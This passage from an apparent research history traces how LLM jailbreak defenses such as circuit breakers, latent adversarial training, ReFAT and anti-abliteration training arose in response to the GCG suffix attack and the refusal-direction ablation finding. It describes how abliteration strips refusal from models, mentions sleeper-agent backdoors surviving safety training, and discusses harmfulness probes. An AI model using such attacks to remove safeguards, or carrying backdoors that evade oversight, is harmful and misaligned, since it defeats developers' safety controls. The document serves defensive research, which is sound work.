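| June 6, 2024 | | Circuit breakers |
| June 17, 2024 | Single-direction paper | |
| July 2024 | | Targeted LAT |
| September 2024 | | ReFAT |
| 2025 | | Extended refusals (May), DeepRefusal |
| 2026 | | Coalson and Hong's ten-round training (February), ART (May), AMRA and Russinovich's wrong answers (August), DDO (September), INSEP (November) |

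### Circuit breakers and the suffix attack

In the announcement of circuit breakers, Zou and colleagues wrote that they wanted to address the "urgent concerns raised by our attack from last July", which was GCG, and the many jailbreaks that followed. Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson worked on both GCG and circuit breakers.

This explanation is credible because the same researchers had described the problem a year earlier. In the GCG paper, Zou and colleagues observed that hardly anyone uses the best defenses for image models, because they need too much compute, lower ordinary performance and usually stop only a narrow class of attacks. The researchers expected a similar "arms race" over language models and called for alternatives to repairing models that can already produce harmful text. Circuit breakers address all three complaints, with a short training run, little measured loss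 of ability and no attacks in the training data. However, developers still apply them as a repair to a finished model.

The method does not use GCG in its training data, which contains no suffixes, or in its loss. Zou and colleagues credit the approach to representation engineering and to RMU, an unlearning method. They cite R2D2, a defense that trains on GCG prompts, as an example of training that generalizes poorly and makes the model less capable. GCG therefore gave them a reason to build a defense, but because of R2D2's weaknesses they had reason not to train against the attack directly.

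The forum preview of the single-direction result appeared 40 days before circuit breakers, early enough to have influenced that work, but there is no sign that it did. Zou and colleagues attribute the discovery of refusal vectors to *Representation Engineering*, and they mention a refusal direction in their own method only as a possible target for rerouted activations in future work. The reference list in their announcement omits the preview, though it includes a post from the same forum about jailbreaking ChatGPT.

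A later test by Truong also suggests that circuit breakers were not meant to protect the refusal direction. After ablation, Llama-3-8B had a refusal score of 5.5 with circuit breakers and 5.7 without them. For Gemma-2-9B, the score was −16.0 in both cases. However, Muhamed and colleagues found that a Llama-3-8B model with circuit breakers rarely gave harmful answers after ablation. Zou and colleagues intended a model with circuit breakers to fail to write a harmful answer even when it doesn't refuse.

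They also tested harmfulness probes, an early version of the activation monitors that companies now use. They trained the probes on the same data as the rerouting method, and stopped an answer if a probe flagged any token as harmful. With over-refusal held at about the same level, a linear probe lowered Llama-3-8B's average attack success rate over five tests from 32.6% to 9.0%, while rerouting lowered it to 3.1%. The attacks were not optimized against the probe. Anthropic added its later probes mainly to save compute.

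### Latent adversarial training

The history of LAT is separate from that of the refusal direction. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work from as early as 2018 that trained vision models against perturbed hidden layers, and related work on language models from 2019. The untargeted version for chat models appeared in March 2024, before the preview of the single-direction result. Its developers wanted to fix failures that nobody had found yet, such as backdoors. The December 2023 post was already public by then, but untargeted LAT does not use a refusal direction.

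Sheshadri and colleagues motivate targeted LAT with two observations. First, models can keep harmful abilities despite adversarial training meant to remove them, for which they cite 13 works, including the GCG paper. Second, fine-tuning changes a model's inner abilities only to a limited extent. One study they cite compares it to putting a "wrapper" around abilities that stay the same. If so, a developer has to act on the abilities themselves to remove them, and perturbing hidden layers is one way to try.

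In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues described a third failure, "sleeper agents", which are models with backdoors that survive safety training. They found that adversarial training could strengthen a backdoor. Sheshadri and colleagues present LAT as a solution to this problem, which is unrelated to suffixes or the refusal direction.

GCG had some indirect influence on targeted LAT. The researchers generated their harmful prompts from examples in AdvBench, the dataset released with GCG, and for jailbreaks they used the two losses from R2D2. But these parts are replaceable, since the researchers removed backdoors using the DPO preference loss and the same kind of perturbation. They also describe circuit breakers as concurrent work, so targeted LAT was not a response to that defense either.

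### ReFAT and the abliteration defenses

The single-direction paper clearly influenced ReFAT. Yu and colleagues cite it as the source of the refusal feature, compute the direction the same way and remove that direction during training. But the problem they set out to solve is the danger of prompt attacks and the large amount of compute needed to train against them. The finding gave them a way to imitate such attacks with little compute, and resistance to ablation was an additional benefit. If they are right that prompt attacks work by suppressing the refusal direction, then prompt attacks and ablation share a mechanism, and it makes little sense to ask which of them ReFAT was meant to defend against.

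DeepRefusal also removes the direction during training. The 2026 defenses go further and treat removing the direction as an attack in itself. Kuo and colleagues explain their motive most directly. They trained models to stay safe after abliteration because they had found that it works in many settings. Coalson and Hong remove several directions because earlier methods removed only one.

Other developers focused on how an attacker finds the direction. Truong argues that earlier defenses overlooked how easy the direction is to extract. Muhamed and colleagues use it to trigger their decoys. Brugere and colleagues recompute it for every training batch, to match an attacker who re-estimates it after each change to the model. Russinovich also draws on evidence that models encode harmfulness separately from refusal. If removing refusal leaves the content of the answers intact, a developer can train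 the model to make that content wrong.

These defenses depend on the single-direction finding in their design, their tests or both, but the first came 11 months after the paper that reported it, and most came in 2026. By then edited models were common, and Brugere and colleagues point to free tools that automate the edit. The spread of these tools and models probably prompted the defenses as much as the original experiment did.

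Researchers have also developed defenses in response to other defenses. For example, Brugere and colleagues developed INSEP partly to fix a weakness they saw in ReFAT, ART and DeepRefusal.

### Whether the methods would have appeared anyway

Researchers were actively working on representation engineering and adversarial training before the single-direction paper, and they might have developed the same defenses without it. This is very plausible for LAT, which extends work that began in computer vision.

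Circuit breakers could also plausibly have been developed without GCG. *Representation Engineering* and RMU had already used losses on activations, so the remaining steps were to choose new training data and a better loss. However, *Representation Engineering* was not independent of GCG. It appeared less than three months after the attack, had the same lead author and used a GCG suffix in its experiments. Without GCG, it might have paid less attention to jailbreaks.

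The components of ReFAT also existed before June 2024. As Young notes, contrastive activation addition, a method that adds mean-difference vectors, had already steered refusal in Llama-2 chat models. Nina Rimsky, who led the work on that method, mentored the project behind Arditi's December 2023 post and coauthored the single-direction paper. So that paper grew out of activation steering too, and another group could have reached a similar result.

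The components of ReFAT already existed, but in July 2024 Sheshadri and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had trained language models to withstand the activation changes used for steering. Two months later, Yu and colleagues did so with the refusal direction in ReFAT and cited the single-direction paper as their basis. This makes a direct influence much more likely than a coincidence. ReFAT probably appeared earlier because of the single-direction paper, though someone might well have developed a similar method within a year or two without it.

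The defenses against abliteration respond to an attack, so they could not have come from representation engineering or adversarial training alone. But the attack might have appeared without the single-direction paper by Arditi and colleagues. Eleven days before that paper, the circuit breaker team published a result in which they used a similar direction to make Llama-3-8B comply with most harmful requests. Their method worked only while the model was running, however, whereas the edited models that people now share derive from Arditi and colleagues' permanent weight edit.

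### What the papers can't settle

Publication dates don't show when a project began. Zou and colleagues may have started on circuit breakers soon after GCG or only after RMU. In their announcement, they don't separate the influence of GCG from that of later jailbreaks. They may also have read the April preview without using it.

Personal contact is even harder to trace. Arditi's team did its work in MATS, a research training program in AI alignment, during the winter of 2023–24, and several of the researchers behind targeted LAT also list MATS as their affiliation. They could have discussed the refusal direction months before either paper came out without leaving a record of it in the papers.
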